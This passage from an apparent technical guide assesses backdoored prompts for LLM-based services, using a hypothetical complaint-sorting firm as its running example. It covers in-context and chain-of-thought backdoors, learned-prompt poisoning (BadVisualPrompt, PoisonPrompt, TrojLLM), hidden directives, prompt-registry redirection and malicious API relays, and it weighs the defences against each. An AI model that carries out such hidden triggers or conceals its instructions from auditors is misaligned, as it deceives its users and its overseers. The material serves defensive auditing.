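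The attack also does badly on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tried it with two corrupted and two clean examples, and the results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3 all stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used the stricter count and reported success rates with GPT-4o of 7.2% on film reviews and 11.8% on news stories, some of which must be ordinary mistakes. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with the older LLaMA2-7B and 47.6% with LLaMA3-8B. On this evidence, a firm that uses a leading commercial model has much less to fear from correctly labelled examples than from a plain rule.

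Ren and colleagues offer a theory of how the attack works. They suppose that the model draws two lessons from the examples, the real task and the attacker's association, and that its answer depends on which lesson the examples support better. If *R* is the probability of the real task given the examples, divided by the probability of the attacker's association given the same examples, then

attack success probability ≤ 1 / (1 + *R*).

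In this theory, each clean example multiplies *R* by at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that the examples favour the attacker by 19 to 1. Then *R* is 1/19 and the limit is 95%. If each clean example doubles *R*, six of them raise it to 64/19, or about 3.4, and the limit drops to about 23%. The formula assumes that a model that learned only one of the two lessons would always follow it, which real models don't quite do.

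The theory suggests adding clean examples as a defence. Ren and colleagues choose half of them for their resemblance to the suspect examples and half because the model already answers them confidently. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. On GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate on news stories from 11.8% to 2.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. On the small model GPT-Neo-1.3B, it cut the rate from 94.8% to 15.2%, but clean accuracy on the same task fell from 69.3% to 58.6%. The complaint firm could easily label a few dozen old complaints to use as clean examples, if its supplier lets it edit the prompt.

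Stronger models are more vulnerable when the corruption is in the reasoning. *BadChain* (2024) adds a trigger phrase and an extra, wrong solution step to some of the worked examples in a prompt. The model then copies the wrong step when a new question contains the phrase. Across six sets of reasoning problems, the average attack success rate was 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

*DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs no trigger in the user's question. The hidden instructions respond to something in the model's own reasoning, such as a plus sign in a calculation. The paper reports success rates above 93.8% on OpenAI's o1 in several kinds of reasoning. The builder also chooses the assistant's suggested opening questions so that none of them sets off the backdoor, and a buyer who tries only those questions will see correct answers.

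When Chen and colleagues adapted these two attacks to programming tasks on their four newer models, the average success rates were lower, at 36–63% for BadChain and 14–58% for DarkMind. The simple word rule beat both on every task. But BadChain and DarkMind were designed for problems such as arithmetic, so the comparison may be slightly unfair.

### Would a reader see the rule?

A rule that orders the model to mislabel certain inputs is visible to anyone who reads the prompt, but a language model checking the prompt can still miss it. Zhang and colleagues inserted a word rule of this kind into each of 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and asked language models to find it. When asked about the intention of the prompt as a whole, GPT-4 caught 84.8% of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 25.3% of the clean ones. In another test, GPT-4 read their 1,084-word prompt and concluded that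 its purpose was to promote an AI company. It described most of the text correctly but missed the malicious rule.

When the models were then asked whether any individual sentence was meant to manipulate the output under certain conditions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both caught every backdoored prompt, and their false alarm rates fell to 5.8% and 7.7%. LLaMA2 and Mistral caught only about 70%. All the inserted rules were of the simplest kind, so the perfect scores are a best case.

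Whether a false alarm rate of 5.8% is acceptable depends on who is checking. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would mean wrongly flagging 174,000 of the three million assistants people had built on OpenAI's platform. If one in a thousand of those assistants were malicious (an invented figure), the check would catch all 3,000, but fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. The complaint firm has only one prompt to check, so a false alarm would mean that an employee has to read a page.

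By 2026, automatic checking had improved. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check instructions from several published attacks, along with clean versions. It caught all the backdoored instructions from the 2024 attack, whether the trigger was a word, a sentence structure or a topic. It missed 20% of those from BadChain and DarkMind, and flagged none of the clean versions. Such audits missed between 60% and 100% of backdoored instructions that software had refined automatically.

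The 20% miss rate comes from a small sample. The researchers ran each test five times, and their miss rates are all multiples of 20%, so the figure may represent a single miss. The perfect score is no more certain, because an auditor that missed 45% of such instructions would still have about a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

The published averages also don't show whether the auditor, GPT-5.4, misses instructions by chance or misses the same ones every time. If it catches a given instruction on four runs out of five and misses it on the fifth by chance, the firm can run the audit five times and read the prompt closely if any run flags it. All five runs would miss the instruction only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the auditor misses certain instructions every time, repeating the audit won't help catch them.

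The absence of false alarms may not hold outside the experiment either. The clean instructions in that test described simple jobs, judging sentiment and doing arithmetic, while a working prompt contains many legitimate conditions. For example, the complaint sorter needs a rule that labels any complaint mentioning an injury as a safety matter. A rule that labels any complaint mentioning a certain heater as "other" has the same form. An auditor can find both rules, but only someone who knows what the firm wants can tell which one it asked for.

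People may not read a prompt even when they can. Anyone who installs a shared skill for an AI agent can open the file first, yet *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected confirmed malicious skills from public registries. It distinguishes attacks that use programs bundled with a skill from those that rely on directives in the instruction file.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, 82 of which hid their purpose behind a harmless cover story. One was presented as a coding assistant and told the user to download a "driver package", as if this were a normal part of installation. The goals the paper lists are mostly theft and control of the victim's machine rather than slanted answers, so these cases are weak evidence about how often suppliers plant biased rules. They are better evidence that malicious text can be publicly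 available for anyone to read and install.

### When the supplier won't show the prompt

Suppliers have an understandable reason to keep prompts secret, because a rival who obtains one can easily copy it and offer the same assistant the next day. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) describes this as a serious threat to developers' intellectual property and reports testing instruction-extraction attacks on 10,000 published GPTs. But as Chen and colleagues note, the secrecy that protects an honest developer also makes a backdoor hard for outsiders to inspect. Secrecy is also weak protection, since carefully worded messages can get an assistant to reveal its instructions, and a thief may therefore read a prompt that the paying customer has never seen.

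A buyer who can't read the prompt can ask the assistant whether it has a backdoor, but the answer comes from a model that is following the suspect supplier's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested this method too, telling the assistant to judge from its outward behaviour and not to reveal its instructions. It reported every backdoor from the 2024 attack but missed 40% of those from BadChain and DarkMind, twice as many as the auditor that could read the text. This comparison also rests on very few runs.

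The model's reasoning may reveal more than its answers. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, gave eight open-weight models secret harmful directives, such as promoting a fictitious investment, and told them not to mention their instructions. In harmful cases where a keyword search found nothing, a second model that read only the reasoning correctly named the directive's specific target 82% of the time. In a matched comparison, the second model succeeded 80.6% of the time with the reasoning and 58.2% with only the final answer.

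That is encouraging, but the directives in this experiment did not depend on a rare trigger. A monitor can detect a backdoor only when its trigger appears. The buyer also needs access to the reasoning, which a hosted service may not provide, and a one-word label such as "other" reveals far less than the long answers in the experiment.

The buyer can also inspect the inputs. ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence less predictable, detected 97% of the news stories containing Zhang and colleagues' two-letter trigger but only 25% of the text messages containing it, perhaps because text messages already contain many odd strings. Its detection rate for sentence-structure triggers was 10% to 22% across the five datasets. It doesn't help against a topic trigger, because the input contains nothing out of place.

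Zhang and colleagues also proposed neutralising the hidden rule. The customer's software puts a sentence before each input that tells the model to ignore the special instruction and concentrate on the task. Against the word trigger on GPT-3.5, this lowered the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Against a topic trigger, they report an average fall from 98.0% to 61.7% on the five models other than GPT-4. But their main results give an average of about 63% for the same trigger and models with no defence, so it is hard to know whether the sentence helped at all.

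The test also favored the defender. The backdoor had the heading "Special Instruction" in the prompt, and the defensive sentence referred to it by that name. A real buyer wouldn't know what to tell the model to ignore. A defensive sentence placed beside a customer's complaint is also at a disadvantage, because it ranks below the developer's instructions.

Chen and colleagues suggest another approach, which they haven't tested. An auditor picks out each condition in the instructions and sends the model pairs of inputs that differ only in whether that condition holds. If the output is consistently harmful when the condition holds, someone looks more closely. A buyer who can't see the instructions can still guess which conditions somebody would profit from. The complaint firm could submit the same report of a smoking heater under several brand names and compare the labels, although it might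 need many pairs before it could put much weight on finding no difference.

Providers, unlike buyers, can train the model to detect tampered prompts. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) uses training data that includes prompts with corrupted worked examples, paired with answers that point out the bad reasoning step and decline to follow it. This training can make the model flag backdoors in clean prompts, so a second round rewards it for leaving those prompts alone. Truong and Le report strong protection across several models and datasets. Their method requires access to the weights, so the complaint firm could only ask its provider whether it does anything similar.

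Reading the prompt is better than any of these methods, and it doesn't require publishing the prompt. With a customised assistant, the provider already has the text. OpenAI reviewed GPTs before publication, but Zhang and colleagues observe that such reviews mostly looked for harmful content, and a sorter that mislabels a few complaints contains no such content. A supplier that refuses to show its prompt to a buyer might still show it to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would first need to ask the complaint firm how it divides up its work, since a rule about heaters could reflect that division or be sabotage.

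## Assessing a supplier who delivers a learned prompt

The complaint firm's best check on a plain-language prompt was to read it. Suppose the supplier offers a new version, a string of odd word fragments that sorts complaints slightly more accurately. An employee who reads the string will find no sentence about heaters, and the supplier can truthfully say that nobody wrote it. But the search that produced it could have favoured strings that misfile certain complaints, and the result would look no odder than a string from a search without that bias.

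### Why reading doesn't help

When a learned prompt is text, the reader sees the same words the model receives, but a vector prompt contains no words. The obvious way to read one is to match each vector to the word whose vector is closest. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this produces gibberish, and that a model given the gibberish instead of the vectors loses all the improvement the prompt had brought. The nearest words therefore leave out whatever made the prompt work.

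A supplier can also choose what those words will be. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained vector prompts for five classification tasks on the language model GPT-2, while pulling the vectors towards a text that had nothing to do with the task. They minimised

task loss + *γ* × (distance between the prompt and the chosen text)

where the loss measures how wrong the model's answers are and *γ* sets the strength of the pull. They tried 62 texts, some of them instructions for other jobs and the rest random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text with an average overlap of at least 94%, and accuracy hardly suffered. For film reviews it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. One prompt that sorted news stories by subject appeared, when translated into words, to be an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. It was right 89.2% of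 the time.

This works because each word is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors besides its own. A supplier can move a vector among these without changing the translation, and even a small move can change the model's answer after passing through all the network's layers. The disguise also reduced accuracy less on larger models. The relative loss on film reviews was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest.

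Khashabi and colleagues imagine a supplier whose prompt ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority. The supplier reassures customers with a translation of the prompt that describes a fair ranking. On this evidence, a buyer should give such a translation no weight.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) offers a better method, InSPEcT. It copies the model's internal representation of the prompt into a second run, where the model generates a description of the task. The descriptions were often accurate for the five tasks studied, and a more detailed version of the method revealed biases that some prompts had picked up from their training data. This might help a buyer find a general bias. But a backdoor affects few inputs, so a description such as "sorts complaints into four categories" would be accurate whether or not the prompt contained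 one.

### Training the task and the backdoor together

The tuning service that Huang and colleagues studied, which supplies a border of pixels to put around every picture, shows how a supplier can train a prompt to do two jobs. In their attack, BadVisualPrompt, the dishonest service picks 5% of the customer's pictures at random, pastes a small black-and-white patch into the bottom right corner of each, and changes the label to one it has chosen, such as "automobile". It then searches for the border *w* that minimises

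average of *L*(*f*(*M*, *w*, *x*), *y*) over clean pictures + *λ* × average of *L*(*f*(*M*, *w*, *x′*), *t*) over altered pictures

In the first term, *x* is a clean picture and *y* is its correct label. *M* is the frozen model, *f*(*M*, *w*, *x*) is its prediction for the picture with the border around it, and *L* is the loss. An honest service would minimise this term alone. With the usual loss, this means making the correct labels more probable, as in the search for text prompts.

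The second term covers the pictures with the patch, *x′*. Its label, *t*, is the one the attacker chose, so the loss is low when the model classifies a patched ship as an automobile. The model's weights don't change in either term. At each step, the software calculates how a tiny change to each pixel in the border would affect the total and adjusts the pixels accordingly, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a border that reacts to a patch looks like.

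*λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives the backdoor relative to the task the customer paid for. At zero, the attacker trains the prompt only for that task. Suppose an adjustment to the border would lower the average loss on altered pictures by 0.5 but raise it on clean pictures by 0.2. With *λ* at 1, the weighted total falls by 0.3, so the search accepts the adjustment. With *λ* at 0.1, the total rises by 0.15, so the search rejects it. An attacker who sets *λ* high risks delivering a prompt that does the ordinary job badly enough for the customer to complain.

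### How well BadVisualPrompt worked

With *λ* at 1, Huang and colleagues rarely had to make that sacrifice. They tested four public models on three sets of pictures, of everyday objects, house numbers and satellite views. In all twelve combinations, at least 99.5% of the triggered pictures got the attacker's label, compared with 9% to 21% under the honest prompt. Clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points, from 72.0% to 68.8%. In five combinations it was slightly higher with the backdoored prompt, so a customer who compared the two prompts on clean accuracy would have preferred the backdoored one in those cases.

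One border could hold three backdoors, each with its own patch position and target label. The attack success rate was above 95% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 78.5% in the other, which had a target label with few training images.

The attack's success depends on where the trigger is, a weakness that backdoors in a model's weights don't usually share. The attack succeeded 84% of the time when the patch was 26 pixels from the border. At 54 pixels the rate was 18%, not far above the 10% expected by chance. For a patch in the middle of the picture, making it larger or altering 15% of the training pictures raised the rate only to about 33%. A higher *λ* helped but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

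An attacker can also optimise the patch, by improving the border and the patch in turn. This brought the success rate for a central patch to 62% on ResNet-50, the oldest of the four model designs, and to between 93% and almost 100% on the other three. The patch itself contributed to this, since the same optimised patches produced the attacker's label in up to 27% of pictures with an untampered border.

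None of these triggers would appear by accident, so if the complaint firm used a bought border to judge photographs of damaged goods, somebody would have to add the patch to a photograph before sending it in. A supplier could sell the patch to people who want undeserved refunds, but couldn't use it to hide honest customers' photographs of burnt heaters. That would require a trigger like the brand's logo. Huang and colleagues didn't test a logo, and it wouldn't always appear near the edge of the picture.

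### Seven defences

Huang and colleagues tried six existing defences and one of their own. The table gives the results for the ordinary, fixed patch.

| Defence | How it works | Result | Cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a label that a very small change can force on any picture | Missed many backdoored prompts on three models | Many false alarms on the fourth, CLIP |
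| MNTD | Trains a detector on the answers that models give with clean and backdoored prompts | Almost perfect | Needs about 60 prompts for training |
| Border detector | Trains a small network to recognise a backdoored border from its pixels | 100% correct | Needs about 60 prompts for training |
| SentiNet | Finds the part of a picture that decided the answer and pastes it onto other pictures | Missed 0–8.3% of triggered pictures on three models and 35.2% on CLIP | Rejected 8.5–11.3% of clean pictures |
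| STRIP | Blends a picture with many others and checks whether the answer stays the same | Missed at most 1.4% of triggered pictures | Rejected 1.2–3.7% of clean pictures; many extra runs of the model |
| Fine-Pruning | Blanks out the faintest pixels in the border | Attack weakened only after more than 70% of the pixels had gone | Accuracy fell along with it, except on CLIP |
| DAPAS | Cleans each picture with a noise-removing network | Attack success fell below 5% | Clean accuracy fell by 38–52 percentage points |

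The paper concludes that all of these defences were ineffective or impractical. This is true of DAPAS, which left the ResNet-50 model with 17% accuracy. It is also true of Neural Cleanse, which was unreliable even when its verdict was correct. It correctly flagged one backdoored prompt but located the trigger in the wrong place. It found the real trigger in another but passed the prompt because the score was just below the alarm threshold. Contradictions like these occurred about half the time.

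The two trained detectors did work, but the objection to them is the amount of computing they need. Tuning one prompt for the everyday objects took about seven hours on a cluster with eight high-end graphics processors, so tuning sixty in sequence would take seventeen and a half days. Huang and colleagues point out that a customer with such resources wouldn't need a tuning service. An outside auditor could use the same detectors for many customers. However, the detectors learned from examples of one attack, and the experiments don't show whether they would recognise a border that a supplier had trained in some other way.

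STRIP performs better than the paper's verdict suggests. It blends other pictures into the input and checks whether the label changes. A strong trigger still forces the attacker's label, while the label on a clean picture changes. Huang and colleagues evaded STRIP on ResNet-50 with an optimised patch. STRIP missed 87% of the triggered pictures, but the attack itself succeeded only 62% of the time. On the other three models, STRIP still caught more than 92% of the optimised triggers. A customer who runs a public model could use STRIP, but would need about 100 extra runs for each picture and a stock of pictures known to be clean. The extra runs make it better suited to a firm that handles a few hundred valuable photographs a day than to one that handles millions.

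Fine-Pruning produced a useful result by accident. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, kept its accuracy even when the researchers removed the whole prompt border, because it could already do the task from a short written description of each label. A customer should therefore find out how well the model performs without the bought prompt, which may add risk and very little benefit.

All these checks assume that the customer tests the same prompt it will later use. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies a supplier that also hosts the model and keeps an extra learned vector, which it can attach or remove. Without that vector, the model labelled triggered pictures about as accurately as clean ones. With it, the model gave the attacker's label to an average of 97.9% of triggered pictures across 17 datasets, while accuracy on clean pictures averaged 60.0%,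 compared with 61.5% without an attack. Detection methods did badly, but the researchers ran them with the extra vector removed, when there was no active backdoor to find. A customer who keeps the prompt and runs the model itself doesn't face this problem.

### Learned prompts for text

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the malicious service provider to research on vector prompts. In its scenario, a user uploads a few labelled examples to an AI company and commissions a prompt. Altering 2 of the 32 examples was enough for the attack to succeed more than 97% of the time on three of the five datasets. But the training also changed the weights of the language model, RoBERTa-large. The customer would therefore have to accept a modified model along with the prompt, and could discover the change by comparing the weights with the public original.

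*POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) attacked three frozen language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B) on six datasets of film reviews, news stories and sentence pairs. It tested both kinds of learned prompt for text: strings of four words and sets of 10 to 32 vectors.

A four-word prompt has little capacity to learn a second task, so the researchers optimised the trigger words too. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level improves the prompt on ordinary examples and on the 5% that contain the trigger, and the upper level searches for trigger words that work better with the improved prompt. The finished prompt and trigger are therefore optimised for each other, much like Huang and colleagues' border and patch.

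The attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs in every combination of model, dataset and prompt type, and on more than 97% with vectors. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 10% compared with a clean prompt, and by less with vectors than with words. Some of these successes would be of little use to an attacker because the prompt is too inaccurate to sell. LLaMA-7B with a backdoored four-word prompt was right 46.5% of the time on a three-label task about how two sentences relate. With vectors at every layer, the same model was right 90.2% of the time on that task, and the attack's success rate was 100%.

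The paper doesn't give a success rate for an honest prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the effect comes from the trigger words alone. It also counts an attack as successful if the model answers with any word from a list the attacker chose, none of which stands for one of the task's real labels. How much harm such an answer does depends on the downstream service. The complaint firm's routing software expects one of four labels. A person will notice if the software reports an error when it gets anything else, but if it files unknown answers under "other" without reporting them, the supplier has achieved its aim.

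These attackers needed the model's internals to calculate how to improve a prompt. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used only queries to an API. When it searched for a prompt and a trigger together, the attack could succeed almost every time, but clean accuracy on a two-label task was about 50%, no better than chance. *TrojLLM* therefore divided the search into stages. It first found an accurate prompt and held it fixed while looking for a trigger. It then added words to the prompt to strengthen the backdoor, keeping the original words in place to protect accuracy.

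Xue and colleagues report that this worked on eight models, including GPT-4, and that the prompts could transfer between models. Their attacker uploads the finished prompt to a sharing website and waits for someone to download it. This is the version that should concern the complaint firm, because the prompt is ordinary text and any hosted model will accept it.

### A watermark that behaves like a backdoor

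An honest supplier may hide a reaction in a prompt as a watermark against theft. PromptCARE, a watermark by Yao and colleagues, has the same lead authors as PoisonPrompt and uses nearly the same training. The developer sets aside 5% or 10% of the training data and chooses "signal" words that differ from the normal answers. The same two-level search then produces a prompt and a secret key. The model replies with a signal word when a query contains the key and answers normally otherwise.

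The developer checks whether a service is using a stolen prompt by sending it 512 queries that contain the key and comparing the answers with those from the developer's own copy. A statistical test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of answers came from the same source. Yao and colleagues treat a value below 0.05 as showing that the prompts are unrelated. In the main tests with vectors, stolen copies had *p*-values of 0.93 or more, even after the thief had trained them further, and unrelated prompts had values below 0.02.

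The test is less reliable for short text prompts. On one set of film reviews, unrelated prompts scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on all three models, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would have accused innocent people of theft. The watermark also reduced accuracy by up to 10% with text prompts, compared with less than 5% with vectors.

A buyer who stumbled on the watermark's key would see a prompt that works normally until certain words appear and then gives a strange answer, just as with PoisonPrompt. Secrecy doesn't distinguish the two, because Yao and colleagues deliberately make the watermark's key hard to spot, swapping in synonyms and placing them mid-sentence so that a thief can't filter them out. A supplier caught with a backdoor could claim it was a watermark, and the training records might be the only evidence either way.

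A watermark has to produce an answer that the developer can recognise, but it doesn't have to send a safety complaint to the wrong team. The complaint firm could ask its supplier to declare any watermark before the sale and give the key to an outside auditor, who would check that the signal words don't affect the routing software. This would settle arguments about a reaction the firm had already found, but it wouldn't rule out others, because the supplier could have a second key that it didn't declare.

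PromptCARE also provides indirect evidence that training a suspect prompt a little further on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Yao and colleagues tested whether thieves could erase the watermark this way, and the key still worked more than 80% of the time after 2,500 further training steps. A backdoor made by almost the same method would probably survive too.

### Which customers are exposed

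Vector prompts are a risk only to customers who run an open model on their own machines or use a cloud service that lets them attach tuned prompts. The complaint firm has text-only access, so it needs to worry only about learned text.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried a backdoored learned prompt on a current model. The largest model in the PoisonPrompt experiments had seven billion parameters, and the versions of GPT-4 available to Xue and colleagues are long out of date. The closest recent studies use readable instructions. *BadTemplate* (2026) hides them in the chat template, a file that determines how software formats messages for the model, and reports success rates of up to 100% on six open and three closed models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) puts them in the system prompt and adds worked examples that support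 them.

Those results can't fill the gap, because a readable rule relies on the model following instructions, whereas a learned prompt exploits numerical details of a particular model, and these may change when the provider replaces it. A new version could break the backdoor, the sorting, or neither. The firm would have to retest the prompt after each replacement without knowing what to look for.

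The firm has little reason to take that on. Capable models already do well with plain instructions, so the firm should compare the learned prompt with a readable one on its own labelled complaints. If the learned prompt is one percentage point more accurate, the firm gains 100 correct labels a day, but the hypothetical heater backdoor would misfile 95 safety complaints a day.

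## Checking the route a prompt takes: registries, relays and hosts

Even if the complaint firm keeps a readable prompt and an employee has approved every line, the prompt still has to get from wherever the firm stores it to the model, and the label has to get back. Anyone who controls a machine on that route may be able to change the text, send it somewhere else or keep a copy. In 2026 researchers found all three problems, though not all in the same place.

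### Prompts that carry settings

LangSmith is a platform from the company LangChain for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. It includes a public prompt registry from which a developer's program can fetch a prompt automatically. Besides the prompt's wording, the fetched file can specify which model to use and the web address to which the program sends its requests.

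These settings have honest uses, such as connecting to a company's own model server. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a dishonest publisher could abuse them. Suppose the complaint firm's software fetches a prompt file that replaces the provider's address with an attacker's. The software assembles the request as usual, attaches the secret key that identifies the firm to the provider, and sends everything to the attacker. The attacker then has the system prompt, the complaint, any order record the software pasted in, and a key that works until the firm cancels it.

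Whoever receives the request can also answer it, so the firm would be using a relay without knowing it, and that relay could change the labels on only the heater complaints. The flaw's official severity score rates the threat to confidentiality as high and the threat to integrity as low. For the complaint firm, the threat to integrity may be the greater one, because the firm can replace a stolen key in minutes but may not discover a misfiled safety complaint for weeks.

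An application was at risk only if (1) its code fetched a public prompt by the owner's name and the prompt's name, (2) an untrustworthy or hacked account had published or modified that prompt, and (3) the application used the prompt without independently checking its contents. The complaint firm would meet the first condition if its supplier delivered through the public registry, and the third if the employee who approved the prompt had read only the wording. The firm has little control over the second, because even an honest supplier's account can be hacked.

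LangChain changed the default in version 0.8.0 of the Python package and 0.6.0 of the JavaScript package, so developers can now fetch another account's public prompt only by turning on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". According to OSV, they should turn it on only after reviewing the prompt itself, because trusting the publisher isn't enough. The option doesn't inspect the prompt, though, and it stays on if the publisher later changes the file.

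The new default also doesn't apply to prompts in the firm's own LangSmith account. Someone who stole an employee's login could store a redirecting prompt there, and the firm's software would fetch it without extra warning.

LangSmith had a similar problem before. In June 2025 The Hacker News reported on AgentSmith, a flaw that Noma Security had discovered. An attacker could publish an agent that sent its traffic through the attacker's server. Anyone who clicked "Try It" on the agent would send the attacker their messages and uploaded files, and possibly an OpenAI key. A user who copied the agent into a company workspace would keep leaking data without any sign of it. LangChain learned of the flaw on 29 October 2024 and fixed it on 6 November, adding a warning for people who copy an agent with a custom server address.

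Refusing by default is a better remedy for the 2026 flaw than showing a warning. Warnings suit people using a website, but the flaw affected programs, which fetch prompts when nobody is there to read a warning.

OSV's broader advice is to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them as carefully as application code. This means checking more than the wording of a plain-language supplier's prompts. An employee can read every sentence of a prompt, find nothing wrong, and still approve a file that sends the firm's complaints to a stranger. The firm could avoid this problem by asking the supplier for plain text and setting the provider's address in its own code.

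### Why encryption doesn't keep a relay out

A firm that uses a relay chooses to send its requests to an intermediary. The usual reasons, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), are lower prices, convenient payment, and access to models that aren't available in the customer's region.

The connection to a relay normally has the same encryption as a bank's website, which works between two machines at a time and so doesn't protect the prompt all the way to the model. The firm's computer agrees on a secret key with the relay and encrypts the request with it. The relay decrypts the request, partly because it has to read which model the firm wants, then encrypts it again with a different key agreed with the provider. An eavesdropper on either connection learns very little, but the whole request and the answer are ordinary text on the relay's own machine.

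A relay's operator can rewrite the request or the answer, choose a cheaper model, or misreport how much text the model processed. If a request passes through several relays, users may be unable to tell from a bad answer which one was responsible.

The firm can't treat every difference between what it sent and what the provider received as an attack, because some changes are harmless. A relay may translate a request from one provider's format to another's, or reuse a stored answer to an identical question.

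### Two studies of relays

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 428 relays: 28 to which they bought access on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen relays touched bait credentials the researchers had planted for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. One used a private key that had passed through it to take cryptocurrency from the researchers.

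Nine relays out of 428 is 2.1%. The rate was 3.6% among paid relays and 2.0% among free ones, but only one of the nine was paid, so the difference can't show whether paying makes a customer safer. Two relays used triggers to evade detection. A relay that attacks only under certain conditions effectively has a backdoor in its own software rather than in the prompt or the model, and a customer who tries it for an afternoon may see nothing wrong.

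Honest operators can also put their customers at risk. A reputable relay that forwards traffic through a weakly secured machine exposes its customers to whoever controls that machine. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys, which handled two billion billed tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text). The decoys collected 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that let it act autonomously.

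In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a more reassuring result for malicious code, with no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and ten charged less than the official prices. The researchers sent each relay a fixed set of ordinary requests for code and setup instructions, then searched the answers for lookalike package names, hidden commands, suspicious links and encoded content.

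A relay that injects code probably does so as a policy, so the number of relays tested matters more than the number of responses. If each response were an independent test, this result would put the injection rate below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. But finding no malicious relay in a random sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate of malicious relays as high as 14%. If the true rate were 2.1%, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, about 65% of such samples would contain no malicious relay, so the two results don't contradict each other.

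The samples still should not be combined into a single figure of nine malicious relays in 448. Liu and colleagues mostly tested free relays from public communities. Wu and colleagues selected relays that had an English interface, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and required a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Neither sample was random, and customers are unlikely to choose from the two groups in the proportions sampled.

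The researchers also gave the relays different opportunities to misbehave. Liu and colleagues tested relays with credentials worth stealing and with agents that use software tools. Wu and colleagues sent harmless requests one at a time and didn't test for stolen keys, so a relay that stole every key it saw could have passed. Wu and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out attacks in those other settings.

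Their remaining checks found that four relays returned tool calls in the first round, although the requests had disabled them. A tool call is an instruction for the customer's software, such as to search a database or run a command. The researchers didn't carry out any of these calls, and none appeared in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. They recommend that the customer's own software ignore forbidden calls, whoever sent them.

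Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. 4,200 tokens is roughly 3,000 English words, probably many times the length of the complaint firm's prompt. The relays may have added text to the prompts they passed to the model, or they may only have inflated the token counts.

The bill doesn't show which it was. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, including the extra tokens at one relay. They note that such overhead may be a disclosed part of the service. The complaint firm sends 10,000 requests a day, so even the smallest surplus would add 42 million tokens a day, and its accountants might notice the increase before its engineers. The firm should then ask the relay for the added text, because 3,000 unexplained words could include a rule about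 heaters.

### Whether the relay delivers the right model

A relay can also undermine the firm's testing by replacing the model the firm tested with another. Wu and colleagues checked for this using 25 questions per model that the official version usually answered correctly and several cheaper models did not. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's.

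Seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten differed enough to be flagged on at least one model. The difference between the price groups had a *p*-value of 0.07, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Some individual results are less likely to be due to chance. At one of the cheaper relays, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model, and it did about as badly in the second round. But seven of the 35 retested pairs of relay and model gained or lost a flag.

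Altered instructions or stored answers could also lower accuracy, so a flag doesn't prove that the relay used a cheaper model. The test can also miss substitutions. In simulations, it flagged every case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Opus 5, but only 4.0% of cases in which GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same cheaper models.

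This kind of quiz wouldn't detect a relay that tampered only with complaints about one heater, because the relay would handle all 25 questions without tampering. A better test would be to send heater complaints by both routes and compare the labels. The firm should repeat the test later, since Wu and colleagues' results changed over time.

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences on the customer's side: a gate that blocks anything its rules don't clearly permit, a screen for unusual responses, and an append-only log. The gate and the screen make sense for a coding agent, where an injected command may look out of place. They would do little for the complaint sorter, because "other" is a permitted and very common label. The log would at least let the firm find out afterwards which label the relay had returned.

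### Theft at the host

Many models run on the servers of companies that didn't build them. These companies, called hosts, are the model providers for the requests they handle. A relay may choose a different host for each request, and the customer may never learn the hosts' names.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of such routes by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services and found breaches at three hosts.

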